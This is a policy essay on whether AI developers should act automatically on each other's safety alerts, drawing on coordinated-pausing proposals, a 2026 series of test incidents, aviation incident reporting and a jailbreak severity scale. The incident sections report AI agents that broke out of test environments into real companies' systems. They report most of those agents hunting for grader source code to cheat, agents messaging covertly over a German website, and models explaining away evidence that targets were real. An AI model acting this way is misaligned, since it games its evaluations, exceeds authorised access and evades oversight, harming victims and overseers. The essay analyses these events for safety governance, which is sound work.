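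Under an agreement without an auditor, A would have to report its failure directly to its competitors. They would then decide together when to restart, and B would probably want to restart before A had finished its repairs. Under the voluntary version, B would read A's published results and might keep training throughout.

### Objections to the scheme

B can't follow the rule unless it knows whether its model is similar to A's. Alaga and Schuett mention architecture, size, training data and computing power as possible criteria, but they leave the definition to later research. I think this gap is the scheme's biggest weakness. One failed test would stop the whole industry if the definition were broad, but B could carry on because of a minor technical difference if it were narrow. And if B decides what counts as similar, its commercial interest will again influence whether it stops.

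A shared auditor could fill part of this gap by comparing the two models without showing either company the other's methods. Alternatively, every recipient could pause, regardless of how similar its model is to A's, until its own model passes the test that A's model failed. The pause would then be a provisional restriction, and B in the example might lose days rather than weeks. This works less well for a half-trained model, which could pass in March and fail in May, so the auditor would have to repeat the test. Jailbreaks are much easier to test for, because B can run A's prompts.

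Checking that others have stopped is fairly simple for a product on sale, since anyone with an account can see whether it is still available, although a private version that B supplies to one client is harder to spot. Checking that training has stopped is harder still, because, as Anthropic points out, companies can conceal a training run far more easily than a government can conceal a missile silo, and the equipment has many other uses. Alaga and Schuett suggest protecting whistleblowers, giving an outside body the right to read documents and interview staff, and having cloud providers cut off computing power during a pause. They also want auditors to confirm that the model tested is the one customers get, because the version of GPT-4 that outside testers examined differed from the one OpenAI released.

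Since mid-October, Anthropic has given six researchers from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, access similar to that of its employees, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes such arrangements but thinks the companies have not given the full access they promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. Even partial access should make it harder to hide a large training run from the evaluators, but this helps B only if C lets evaluators in too.

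A developer can avoid failing a test by not running it. An automatic pause makes this more tempting, because a failure would stop the developer's work and alert its rivals. The developer could also train its model to pass the known tests without removing the danger. Alaga and Schuett reply that testers can keep their questions secret, change them often and involve people at several stages. They add that the scheme rewards safety research, since each company would suffer from the others' failures and would want to help prevent them.

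The better reply is to have the auditor or the law decide whether to test, instead of the developer. But auditing is profitable, so a single auditor would probably soon have competitors, and developers could choose the most lenient one. Mowshowitz similarly worries that companies could game legally required risk reports. A law that named the tests or licensed the testers would solve most of these problems, though it would take time to pass.

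A leading company might also trigger a pause on purpose to hold back its competitors, or a company that had fallen behind might do so to catch up. Alaga and Schuett think that open test methods and whistleblowers would make this risky, because many employees would have to take part in the deception. Their argument is fairly convincing for faked results, but less so for a company that pushes for a test it knows its rival will fail.

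The weakest-link argument also works against any pause that leaves out some developers. In 2023 Alaga and Schuett thought the worry about China was exaggerated, because they expected pauses to be short, American export controls to restrict the supply of advanced chips, and Chinese companies to have less reason to build frontier models for fear of their own government. The last reason now looks weak, since the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could reportedly match Fable's exploit.

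The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) argues that every state and business would have a strong incentive to defect from a pause, and that nobody could enforce one against a sufficiently powerful government. It adds that a working pause would involve surveillance of computing worldwide. The political signs are also poor. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown in September 2026 and that China's *Global Times* newspaper called the idea an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

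This objection is strong against a long pause but weaker against a short one. If the best outside model is six months behind, a five-week pause among the leaders still delays the first appearance of the dangerous ability. A pause does much less about an ability that outsiders already have, and a jailbreak that works on a freely downloadable model may well be one.

### The 2026 calls for a pause or a slower pace

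In its June statement, Anthropic said that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Alaga and Schuett had already proposed that a failed test trigger the pause, that meeting a safety standard lift it, and that an auditor or regulator adjudicate. They didn't set the thresholds for triggering or lifting a pause, and neither did Anthropic.

Anthropic added that several well-resourced developers in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions and be able to verify that the others had stopped. It expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so. It said that one company could pause immediately, but that this would mainly change who was in the lead. Anthropic was stating a conditional intention rather than proposing automatic action, since no particular finding would require anyone to stop.

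The July statement that Gao signed was not such a proposal either. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, more than 1,200 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to support developing tools for slowing AI research if that became necessary. They didn't agree on what the tools should be. John Schulman, chief scientist at the developer Thinking Machines, wanted companies to design them voluntarily before the government stepped in. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but he preferred a plan to a panicked response.

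In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for outside evaluators inside every frontier company, then common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democratic countries, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments. He committed Anthropic only to the evaluators and wrote that pacing didn't mean halting training. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match that commitment, and Elon Musk of xAI replied "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* sensibly treats neither reply as a full endorsement of the plan.

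OpenAI also asked members of Congress whether a coordinated slowdown would be legal, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Is OpenAI Pushing To ‘Pace’ AI Development*. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that the law may treat such a deal as an agreement among competitors to restrict output. None of the September proposals contained an automatic trigger. The evaluators would report incidents, but other companies would have no duty to respond.

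The closest later proposal came on 22 November from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that he wants developers to commit to common limits and not cross them until researchers reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. The limits would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. The proposal has the preset trigger and release condition that Anthropic had asked for, but Pachocki gave neither a first limit nor a starting date. Unlike in coordinated pausing, each company would stop when its own model reached the limit, whether or not anyone had sent an alert. Perplexity is presumably easier to measure than danger, but a model could stay within the limit and still be good at something harmful.

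A week later, Amodei (2026) proposed rules for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He rejected stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable" but wanted limits on its speed. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes an initial waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a company couldn't use a much more capable new model to help build the next one, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Regulators could also block models that passed certain capability thresholds without a matching improvement in safety, though Amodei proposed no values for the thresholds.

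Anthropic is trying a milder version on itself, with a 14-day wait. It has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Amodei said that no safety incident had caused the delay and that smaller-scale research would continue. The delay is voluntary and does not oblige other developers to slow down.

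Some critics want to go much further, with a permanent ban that wouldn't depend on alerts. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

Amodei's waiting period is automatic in the sense that every much more capable model would trigger it, even if nobody had found a danger. But it would restrict only the company that built the model. If A's new model failed the virus test during those 60 to 90 days, B could keep training its own unless a regulator stepped in.

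## The case for leaving each developer to review and decide

Today, a developer that receives a shared alert can review it and do nothing. There are reasons to keep this arrangement, even though the recipient has a financial incentive to dismiss the warning. The recipient knows its own systems better than the sender does, the first report of an incident often turns out to be wrong, and companies may send fewer alerts if any alert can shut down a product.

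### What the recipient knows

Suppose A shares a jailbreak with B, and a rule requires B to block the topic at once. B's model may already refuse the prompts or produce code that doesn't run. It may also have a worse version of the flaw that appears only when someone rewords the prompts, which a block on A's exact wording wouldn't catch. B may know that hospital security staff use the same function every day to test their networks. A can't see any of this, and a rule written beforehand can't allow for much of it.

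Anthropic's review in July 2026 is the best real example. After OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face during a test, Anthropic searched its own records for anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the search covered 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems. The cause was a wrongly configured test environment, whereas OpenAI's incident involved a software flaw. If a rule had required every developer to repair OpenAI's flaw, Anthropic could have complied in full and missed its own problem. The two victims that Anthropic first reached hadn't noticed the intrusions, so it seems unlikely that anyone else would have found them soon.

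But a company's knowledge helps only if it reaches the people who decide. OpenAI admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that in late May one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant this was. They made repairs and let the tests resume, and the attack on Hugging Face began six days after that incident opened. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such warning signs.

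Anthropic had a smaller failure of the same kind. It says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that automated monitors flagged some flawed training environments, but human reviewers wrongly dismissed the flags as false positives. As a result, the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. The reviewers made these mistakes even though they worked for the company, knew its systems and were not assessing a rival's claims.

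### How far to trust a first report

OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack changed considerably in the weeks after it was first published. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called its findings preliminary and described the models as fixated on solving a test. A week later it added that the models had also used accounts on four other services. At the end of August, OpenAI and outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, published much fuller reports. According to NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026), the attack was much larger and more severe than OpenAI had first indicated. The agents already had a way to cheat on the test, and most of those that broke into Hugging Face were looking for the source code of the software that would grade them. A developer that acted on the July account might have spent August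 hiding test answers, which would not have addressed the reason most of those agents broke in.

Anthropic also changed its account of its incidents. On 30 July it judged them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which a model's behavior differs from what its developer wants. On 31 August it said the models had also shown two alignment problems. They had explained away evidence that their targets were real, and they had been willing to cause harm to finish a narrow task. In a later assessment, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not led it to expect misalignment this severe.

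This is good evidence that early reports are unreliable, but it also weakens the argument that recipients should wait for better ones, because the main revisions all made the danger look worse. A company describing its own accident has a reason to prefer the milder reading, so a recipient who waited for proof of a serious problem would have waited about a month. A company describing a rival's product may instead overstate the danger, as Amazon possibly did with Fable.

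The Frontier Model Forum argues that if a deadline assumes the sender has finished its analysis, the sender will either file a premature report or face an unrealistic burden. The Forum is writing about reports to governments, but an automatic rule among developers would add to the pressure, because the sender would have to be right on the first day if other developers had to act on its alert that day.

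### Why companies might share less

If alerts trigger automatic action, a developer may hold back one that would force it to restrict its own best-selling model. Even under a voluntary scheme, a developer gets little from sharing beyond the hope that others will one day do the same.

Some invented numbers show how large this effect would have to be. Say that developers find 100 real dangers in a year. Under a voluntary scheme they share 80 of them, and recipients respond properly to 60%, so 48 dangers get a proper response. Under an automatic rule recipients respond to every danger that developers share. The rule therefore does better as long as developers still share more than 48, and it does worse if sharing falls below that. In general, the automatic rule comes out ahead when

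sharing under the rule > sharing without it × the proportion of alerts that recipients handle well.

If recipients handle 90% of alerts well, the threshold rises to 72, and even a modest drop in sharing makes the rule a mistake. The argument about sharing is therefore strongest for someone who thinks developers review alerts competently. Someone who thinks developers ignore most alerts should accept a large loss of information in exchange for action on the alerts that are still shared.

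The calculation treats all dangers as equal, which makes the automatic rule look better than it is. Companies would first withhold findings about their most valuable products, which are probably the ones others most need. They would also find near misses easy to withhold. If an agent tests a boundary and fails to cross it, there is no victim to complain, and other companies will hear of it only if the developer tells them. Jacob Krell, the security specialist who doubted that rules could describe most agent failures, told Infosecurity Magazine that near misses would be the most valuable thing to share.

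The argument applies mainly to reports that a company makes about itself. A company that finds a flaw in a rival's product loses nothing when the rival has to restrict that product, and might gain customers. An automatic rule could therefore lead companies to make too few reports about themselves and too many about their rivals.

OpenAI's experience gives the argument some support. Shortly after the company's disclosure, Arnold and Llerena (2026) predicted in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that companies that volunteered information would face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. By mid-September, Senator Josh Hawley and more than 15 American states had opened investigations into OpenAI over the attack, and other developers will have noticed. However, OpenAI could hardly have kept quiet, since Hugging Face had already announced the attack.

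A harder problem for the argument is that companies already withhold information even when no alert can shut down anything. NPR describes an investigation, which Reuters first reported, into what was probably a separate group of OpenAI agents. Outside researchers found that these agents began getting onto the open internet in May and turned a German website into a place to exchange messages. The researchers wrote that OpenAI appeared to know and never disclosed it. OpenAI did not respond to NPR's questions about the website. If the researchers are right, fear of lawsuits or embarrassment can be enough to keep a company silent, and a promise not to restrict its products would remove only one of its reasons for silence.

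### NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System

Pilots face a similar choice when they make a mistake that nobody else has noticed. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can fine them or suspend their licences, so they have good reason not to tell the agency. The FAA launched a voluntary reporting programme on 30 April 1975, and by 15 August it had agreed that NASA, which doesn't regulate pilots, would receive the reports instead. The Linux Foundation named the resulting programme, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, as the model for SAFE.

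Under the program described in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), anyone may file a report, including pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and dispatchers. A report can describe an unsafe event or just a hazardous situation, according to ASRS (2018). The reporter's name and contact details go on a strip attached to the form. NASA date-stamps the strip and returns it, normally without keeping a copy. It also removes anything from the report that could identify the people involved. The FAA promises not to ask NASA for reports or use them to punish anyone.

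The strip matters if the FAA hears about the mistake from somebody else. The FAA may then still record a violation, but it will not impose a fine or a suspension if the pilot meets four conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It didn't involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot lacks the competence to fly.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
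- The pilot can prove that he or she reported it to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when he or she learned of it or should have.

A pilot who quickly reports an honest mistake therefore gets valuable protection, but SAFE, as drafted, offers developers nothing comparable.

NASA also sends out warnings. When a report contains urgent information, NASA removes the identifying details and promptly passes the rest to the FAA and "other interested parties". The FAA's circular doesn't require those parties to act. The FAA undertakes to correct defects as necessary, which leaves it to judge what is necessary. Mandatory orders to airlines come through a separate process. NASA's warnings are therefore non-binding alerts that each recipient reviews.

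The evidence that protection increases reporting is weaker than the system's reputation suggests. The FAA says it brought in NASA because anonymity would increase the flow of information, and that NASA has never breached confidentiality. But its circular gives no figures for reporting with and without the protections. Researchers would also struggle to separate the protections' effects, since NASA (2021) lists confidentiality, independence and freedom from punishment together as principles of the system. Eisenbraun had already asked, in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, whether immunity was the vital provision. Pilots very plausibly report more when a report protects them, and the programme has lasted for decades, but neither fact shows how many reports would disappear without immunity.

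The comparison with AI has other weak points. NASA can hide one pilot among many thousands, but readers of an anonymous report about a new frontier model could narrow its source to perhaps six companies. The comparison also fits the near misses much better than an attack like the one on Hugging Face, because the system excludes accidents and crimes. NASA passes those reports to the authorities with names attached, so a report of such an attack might well have lost its protection.

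Most importantly, the immunity protects the pilot from punishment but doesn't stop the FAA from acting on the aircraft. If a mechanic reports a dangerous part, the FAA can correct the defect without punishing the mechanic. A similar scheme for AI could spare A any penalty for reporting and still require A and B to restrict their models. A would probably see little difference between a penalty and a restriction, though, because it owns the product and would lose the revenue, whereas a pilot who reports a fault in an airliner usually doesn't own it.

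### What the companies did in the summer of 2026

The incidents of 2026 show how developers respond to bad news when they have no duty to act on it. Most of the dates below come from the companies, including OpenAI's post of 4 August (2026) about incidents at outside testers. For Meta, Willison (2026) quotes CNN's report in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms* covers Google's admission. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the Australian dates from emails and texts.

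| Date in 2026 | Who learned what | What they did | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 July | OpenAI opened a security incident after its agents caused an outage | Made repairs and resumed its security tests | OpenAI |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, whose staff detected an intruder | Hugging Face contained the attack | OpenAI |
| 16 July | Hugging Face told the public that an AI agent had attacked it | OpenAI's tests carried on | OpenAI |
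| 19–20 July | A security alert led OpenAI to its own agents, which it linked to the attack on 20 July | Began stopping the tests and contacted Hugging Face | OpenAI |
| 21 July | The public and other developers learned that OpenAI's models were responsible | OpenAI had locked away the main model by 28 July | OpenAI |
| 23–24 July | Anthropic searched its records and found three incidents, the earliest from April | Stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July | Anthropic |
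| 27 July | Anthropic notified its test contractor, Irregular, and the three victims | Two victims began repairs with Anthropic, which kept trying to reach the third | Anthropic |
| 28 July | The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) detected unsanctioned activity in its own tests | Contained it in about an hour and told OpenAI on 3 August | OpenAI |
| 29 July | Irregular told OpenAI that its models had also reached the internet | Irregular paused the tests | OpenAI |
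| 30 July | Anthropic published its findings | Urged other developers to search their own records | Anthropic |
| 5 August | Meta confirmed that its model had broken into a company | Blamed a mistake by Irregular | Willison |
| By 12 August | OpenAI staff had noted that an agent entered an Australian Medicare site in June | Emailed the Australian government on 10 September | Information Age |
| 18 September | Google confirmed that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May | Said that it had notified the authorities | Hindustan Times |

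Anthropic's response is the clearest success for voluntary review. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's disclosure, stopped its own tests on the first day and had found all three incidents by the second. OpenAI had no power to require this. Anthropic credits OpenAI's public disclosure with prompting the review and doesn't mention a message through the Frontier Model Forum's private channel.

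The publicity may explain some of the speed. The attack was news around the world, and Anthropic could expect customers and officials to ask whether the same thing had happened there. A confidential alert from a competitor would create much less of this pressure. The response was also manageable because Anthropic didn't have to take a product off the market. It paused outside security tests of unreleased models, and it paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. By contrast, Fable was on sale when Amazon reported the jailbreak in it, and Anthropic concluded after a review that the product could stay on the market.

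### The shared contractor

The security firm Irregular ran tests for Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google in which models from all four reached real organisations. Anthropic says neither it nor Irregular knew about the open internet connection until Anthropic's review. Irregular learned of it on 27 July and told OpenAI two days later. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Irregular says it informed all the affected developers in late July.

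The news therefore travelled from OpenAI to Anthropic, from Anthropic to Irregular, and from Irregular back to OpenAI and the others in little more than a week. Only Anthropic is known to have begun a search because of another developer's disclosure. Meta and Google probably learned of their incidents from Irregular, and the press reports don't describe either searching its own records after 21 July. Irregular may also have been contractually required to tell its clients, in which case its disclosure to them wasn't entirely voluntary.

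An internal alert started OpenAI's investigation three days after Hugging Face's announcement. As far as OpenAI's timeline shows, the company didn't find its own agents by following up that announcement. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, adds that OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. Until that ordinary request, the two companies had been investigating the same attack separately.

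The four developers shared a contractor, Irregular, so their incidents are weaker evidence of a general problem than four separate failures would be. Irregular told Reuters that Meta's incident had the same cause as Anthropic's, according to Security Affairs' *Meta AI Model Hacked a Company During Testing*. Irregular also told CTech that the models went astray so rarely, and so late in the tests, that normal monitoring could easily miss it. This would explain why several capable companies overlooked the incidents for months, though Irregular has an obvious interest in that explanation.

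Irregular told the public much less than it told its clients. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* reports that the findings Irregular published in August gave no total number of incidents and no dates for its corrective measures. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, complained that an outside reader couldn't check any of the findings. A developer that wasn't Irregular's client but used a similar test environment would have learned little from them about what to look for.

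### Whether an automatic rule would have done better

Between 16 and 20 July, the public knew that an AI agent had attacked Hugging Face but not whose agent it was. A rule that automatically restricts flagged models would have had no model to restrict. To have any effect, it would have had to apply to every developer, for example by making them all stop their security tests whenever an unidentified agent attacks a company.

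Such a rule would not have helped Hugging Face, which had already contained the attack, but it could have helped OpenAI. The agents had begun attacking OpenAI's own network on 13 July. A general halt on 16 July would have come three days before they gained full control of a research cluster, a group of linked computers. However, OpenAI expects attacks by AI agents to become more common, and many will presumably come from criminals using models that no developer can switch off. Every developer would then repeatedly stop its tests because of attacks unrelated to it.

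A binding duty to review logs would have burdened developers much less than automatic action. Each developer could have been given two days after Hugging Face's announcement to search its logs and state whether the agent might be its own. OpenAI took about a day after its internal alert to find the link with Hugging Face, so a search that began on 16 July might have found the agents before they took over the cluster. The duty would also work before anyone knew where the agent came from.

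Once OpenAI had identified itself on 21 July, an automatic rule could have stopped similar tests elsewhere. At Anthropic, it would have stopped them two days sooner. But the known incidents at Anthropic and Google had already happened, in April and May. It is hard to say whether the rule would have prevented other incidents at Irregular, which has not published a full list of them.

The best argument for the rule comes from tests at AISI, a British government body. AISI began them on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's disclosure. It turned off the models' cybersecurity safeguards and deliberately gave them live internet access. It later identified 19 events in which models went beyond what it had authorised. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involved another developer's models. Anthropic, which had stopped its own tests on 23 July, has confirmed that Claude Mythos 5 was among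 the models that misbehaved. Anthropic later said its pause on outside testing covered unreleased models. Vetted partners had been using Mythos 5 since June, which may be why AISI's work continued. An automatic halt that also bound outside testers would have prevented these events.

AISI told The Record that its investigation found no harm, so the halt would have had only a modest benefit here. It would also have delayed tests that governments use to find out how dangerous the models are. AISI had good reason to follow the news about Hugging Face, yet it went ahead within the week. An expert recipient can read a warning and sincerely decide that its own precautions are good enough.

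Anthropic itself adopted automatic action after reviewing its incidents. If a model now tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, a classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a member of staff. Anthropic has asked outside testers to end any test in which a model goes beyond its permitted targets. These rules are easier to accept than a rule triggered by a competitor's alert, because Anthropic controls the detector and a false alarm usually ends only one test run.

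Google's case is harder to classify. If Irregular told Google about the incidents in late July, Google kept them from the public for about seven weeks, until the Wall Street Journal reported them. Google said it didn't need to announce them because its safety checks had worked as intended and Gemini had stopped by itself each time. Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* quotes a Google executive as saying the company had made sure the three victims knew and had worked with its partner on changes to the tests. Google may therefore have reviewed the incidents well but told no one else, which deprived other developers of some useful evidence. Anthropic had seen only its newest model stop unprompted after recognising a real target, and would surely have liked to know that a competitor's model had done so in May.

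In the Australian case, the delay came before there was an alert to review. OpenAI found the Medicare breach while searching for other incidents after the attack on Hugging Face, then took at least four weeks to send its email. No rule about how recipients respond could have helped during those weeks. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) quotes him as saying the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". A developer can follow that advice more easily if a partial report will lead others to investigate rather than shut something down. The recipient also needs someone whose job is to read the report. Officials saw OpenAI's email on 11 September, and the news took nine days to reach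 the prime minister's office.

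## The case for a response graded by severity

A graded response falls between automatic action and case-by-case review. Developers agree beforehand what each severity level requires, so that they restrict a model immediately only for the most serious findings and review everything else. North American electricity companies already receive alerts that work roughly this way. For AI, the most detailed attempt is the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which Anthropic published as an early draft at the start of July 2026, just after Fable returned to the market.

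### Why the response should depend on severity

Jailbreaks are too common for a rule that treats them all alike. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours in April 2026. The institute also jailbroke Fable within hours in single exchanges and within days in longer agent tasks. Better defences help. Anthropic reported in January that more than 1,700 hours of attacks on its safeguards had produced no universal jailbreak, but attackers still found narrower ones. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* cites a proof, published in June by Apostol Vassilev of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that no finite set of guardrails can stop every hostile prompt.

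Few frontier models would stay on sale for long if every jailbreak forced a withdrawal. But without any forced withdrawals, the response to the worst jailbreaks would depend on a review by the company that would lose the most from a withdrawal.

Suppose developers A, B and C adopted the rule below. The responses and times are invented, but the levels come from the CJS scale.

| Level of A's finding | What B and C must do |
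|---|---|
| CJS-0 | Log it |
| CJS-1 | Review it within 30 days |
| CJS-2 | Review it within a week |
| CJS-3 | Review it within 48 hours, and block the topic if the review is still unfinished |
| CJS-4 | Block the topic at once and review afterwards; the block lapses after 72 hours unless a reviewer confirms it |

Only a CJS-4 finding leads to automatic action on the first day, and that restriction is provisional. At CJS-3, B loses a product feature if it reviews slowly, which gives it a reason to keep enough reviewers on duty. At CJS-4, however, B could get its feature back by doing nothing for three days, so someone other than B would have to decide whether to confirm the block.

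Grading also eases the concern that companies will stop sharing, because most alerts would require only some staff time from the sender and the recipients. It eases that concern less for the most severe findings, because a developer that discovers a CJS-4 jailbreak in its own best-selling model still has a reason not to report it. Grading also gives that developer a reason to understate the severity and report the jailbreak as CJS-3.

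### How the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale works

The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If each level were four times as serious as the last, for example, a CJS-4 jailbreak would be 16 times as serious as a CJS-2.

A grader scores the jailbreak on four axes:

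- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available, such as vulnerability scanners, public collections of attack code and other AI models. The top score of 4 is for output at the level of a human expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it. The score falls if much of the output is wrong and the attacker needs expertise to pick out the good parts.
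- **Breadth of capability gain** is the number of different targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill it takes to get from knowing the technique to a working attack. A jailbreak that works on the first or second try scores high, and one that needs skilled prompting and many retries scores low.
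- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public technique gets the full score, as does one so easy to find that it might as well be public. A technique scores 0 if finding it takes months of specialist work or if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential.

Capability gain and ease of weaponization concern different skills. One jailbreak might produce attack code that impresses professional hackers but take an expert in language models a week to operate. Another might work for anyone who can type a sentence but produce only what is in a beginner's textbook.

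The grader then works out the level in four steps:

1. Score capability gain. If the score is 0, stop and grade the finding CJS-0.
2. Otherwise score the other three axes and add up all four scores.
3. Convert the total into a level.
4. Raise the level if the calculation seems to understate the danger, but never lower it.

Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise a jailbreak's severity level. The jailbreak may have yielded something dangerous in itself, such as a new and hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable. Developers may have no way to fix the weakness soon, or the jailbreak may become much worse when combined with other unfixed ones. The list isn't exhaustive, and Anthropic doesn't specify who decides whether to raise the level.

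Mitchell (2026) gives an example from each end of the scale in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*. A publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is a CJS-4. A harmless demonstration of SQL injection, an old database attack covered in many tutorials, is a CJS-0.

Adding the scores lets a high score on one axis make up for a low one on another. A jailbreak that gives expert-level help (4) but is narrow, hard to use and secret (0 on each) totals 4. One that gives a little help (1) and scores 2 on each of the other three axes totals 7. The total may rank a widespread nuisance above a hidden technique that could do enormous damage. The only way to correct this is through the power to raise a level.

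Adding the points makes more sense if each point multiplies the danger, as Anthropic hints when it calls the scale "logarithmic in spirit". But a 0 on such a scale leaves the total unchanged, so without the rule about zero capability gain, a useless jailbreak could still earn a high grade for being public and easy to use.

Anthropic has published much less about the response than about the grades. In its June post on Fable's return, Anthropic promised to begin deploying preliminary mitigations for the most severe class of jailbreak immediately "upon confirmation of severity". It was also setting up a team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. In AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, Amy Herzog, security chief of Amazon's cloud business, thanked Anthropic for its "commitments and SLAs", meaning promised response times. But the June post she was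 praising gives no number of hours or days, and the text of the July draft doesn't assign an action to each level. Developers would still have to write something like the right-hand column of the table above.

### How the grade of one flaw falls over time

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, logging software used in a vast number of products. An attacker could use the flaw to run almost any code on an affected machine. IBM's *What is Log4Shell?* estimates that 10% of all digital assets were vulnerable.

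In Anthropic's first hypothetical example, somebody jailbreaks a model in December 2021 and the model finds Log4Shell, which no other tool or model can find at the time. The finding gets a serious grade because the capability gain is large. A grader could also raise the grade because the flaw is new, critical and in widely used software, even if the jailbreak works for nothing else.

Now suppose somebody jailbreaks a present-day model and it finds the same flaw. Every scanner already detects Log4Shell, so attackers no longer need a model to find it. The capability gain is therefore 0, which ends the scoring, and the finding is rated CJS-0 even though the model did the same thing in both cases.

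The change can happen within days. After the Log4j flaw became public on 9 December 2021, the security firm Check Point counted 40,000 attempted attacks in the first 12 hours and 830,000 after three days, according to ITPro's *Log4Shell*. A model that could only identify the flaw would have been extremely valuable to an attacker on 8 December but of little use on the 12th, even though companies running Log4j were in far greater danger by then.

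A CJS-0 doesn't mean that the underlying flaw is harmless, because a CJS level describes how much a jailbroken model adds to an attacker's options. Log4Shell still has the maximum score of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard scale for how severe software flaws are. MITRE's *Log4Shell and Endemic Vulnerabilities in Open Source Libraries* (2022) calls such flaws "endemic" because companies struggle to work out which of their products contain the faulty code, and it can turn up in new products years after a fix exists.

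### An illustration with the Fable report

The scale didn't exist when Amazon reported its jailbreak of Fable in June. The scores below are unofficial illustrations based on the published facts.

| Axis | Published facts | Illustrative score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Many less capable models found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tested wrote the same exploit demonstration | 0, if Anthropic's tests are right |
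| Breadth | The technique revealed several vulnerabilities and produced one exploit | Low, but above 0 |
| Ease of weaponization | An ordinary request to fix some code was enough | Fairly high |
| Discoverability | Almost anyone could think of the request, but Amazon reported it privately | Full or 0 |

On Anthropic's evidence, the finding shows no capability gain, so it rates CJS-0 and the scores on the other three axes don't count. With a capability gain of 1, they would count in full. If they were 1, 2 and 2, for example, the total would be 6. Capability gain was the most disputed score in the Fable case, and it would have almost entirely determined the severity rating.

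That score depends on whether the grader judges what Amazon's researchers obtained or what their technique could obtain. Katie Moussouris, the security expert who read their paper, said the flaws in their test code were publicly listed or planted. Other models found the same flaws, but that doesn't show whether the request would let Fable find flaws that no other model could. An outside grader could check by trying the request on difficult code whose flaws only top specialists have found.

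Discoverability can also be hard to score. *Feds freaked over Fable 5 after simple 'fix this code' prompt* (Lyons, 2026) reports Moussouris's account that the jailbreak was a three-word request. Under the draft, a technique that simple gets the full score because it might as well be public, but one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets 0. Amazon's finding seems to fit both descriptions. The full score is surely the better choice, since Amazon's discretion couldn't stop anyone else from typing the same words.

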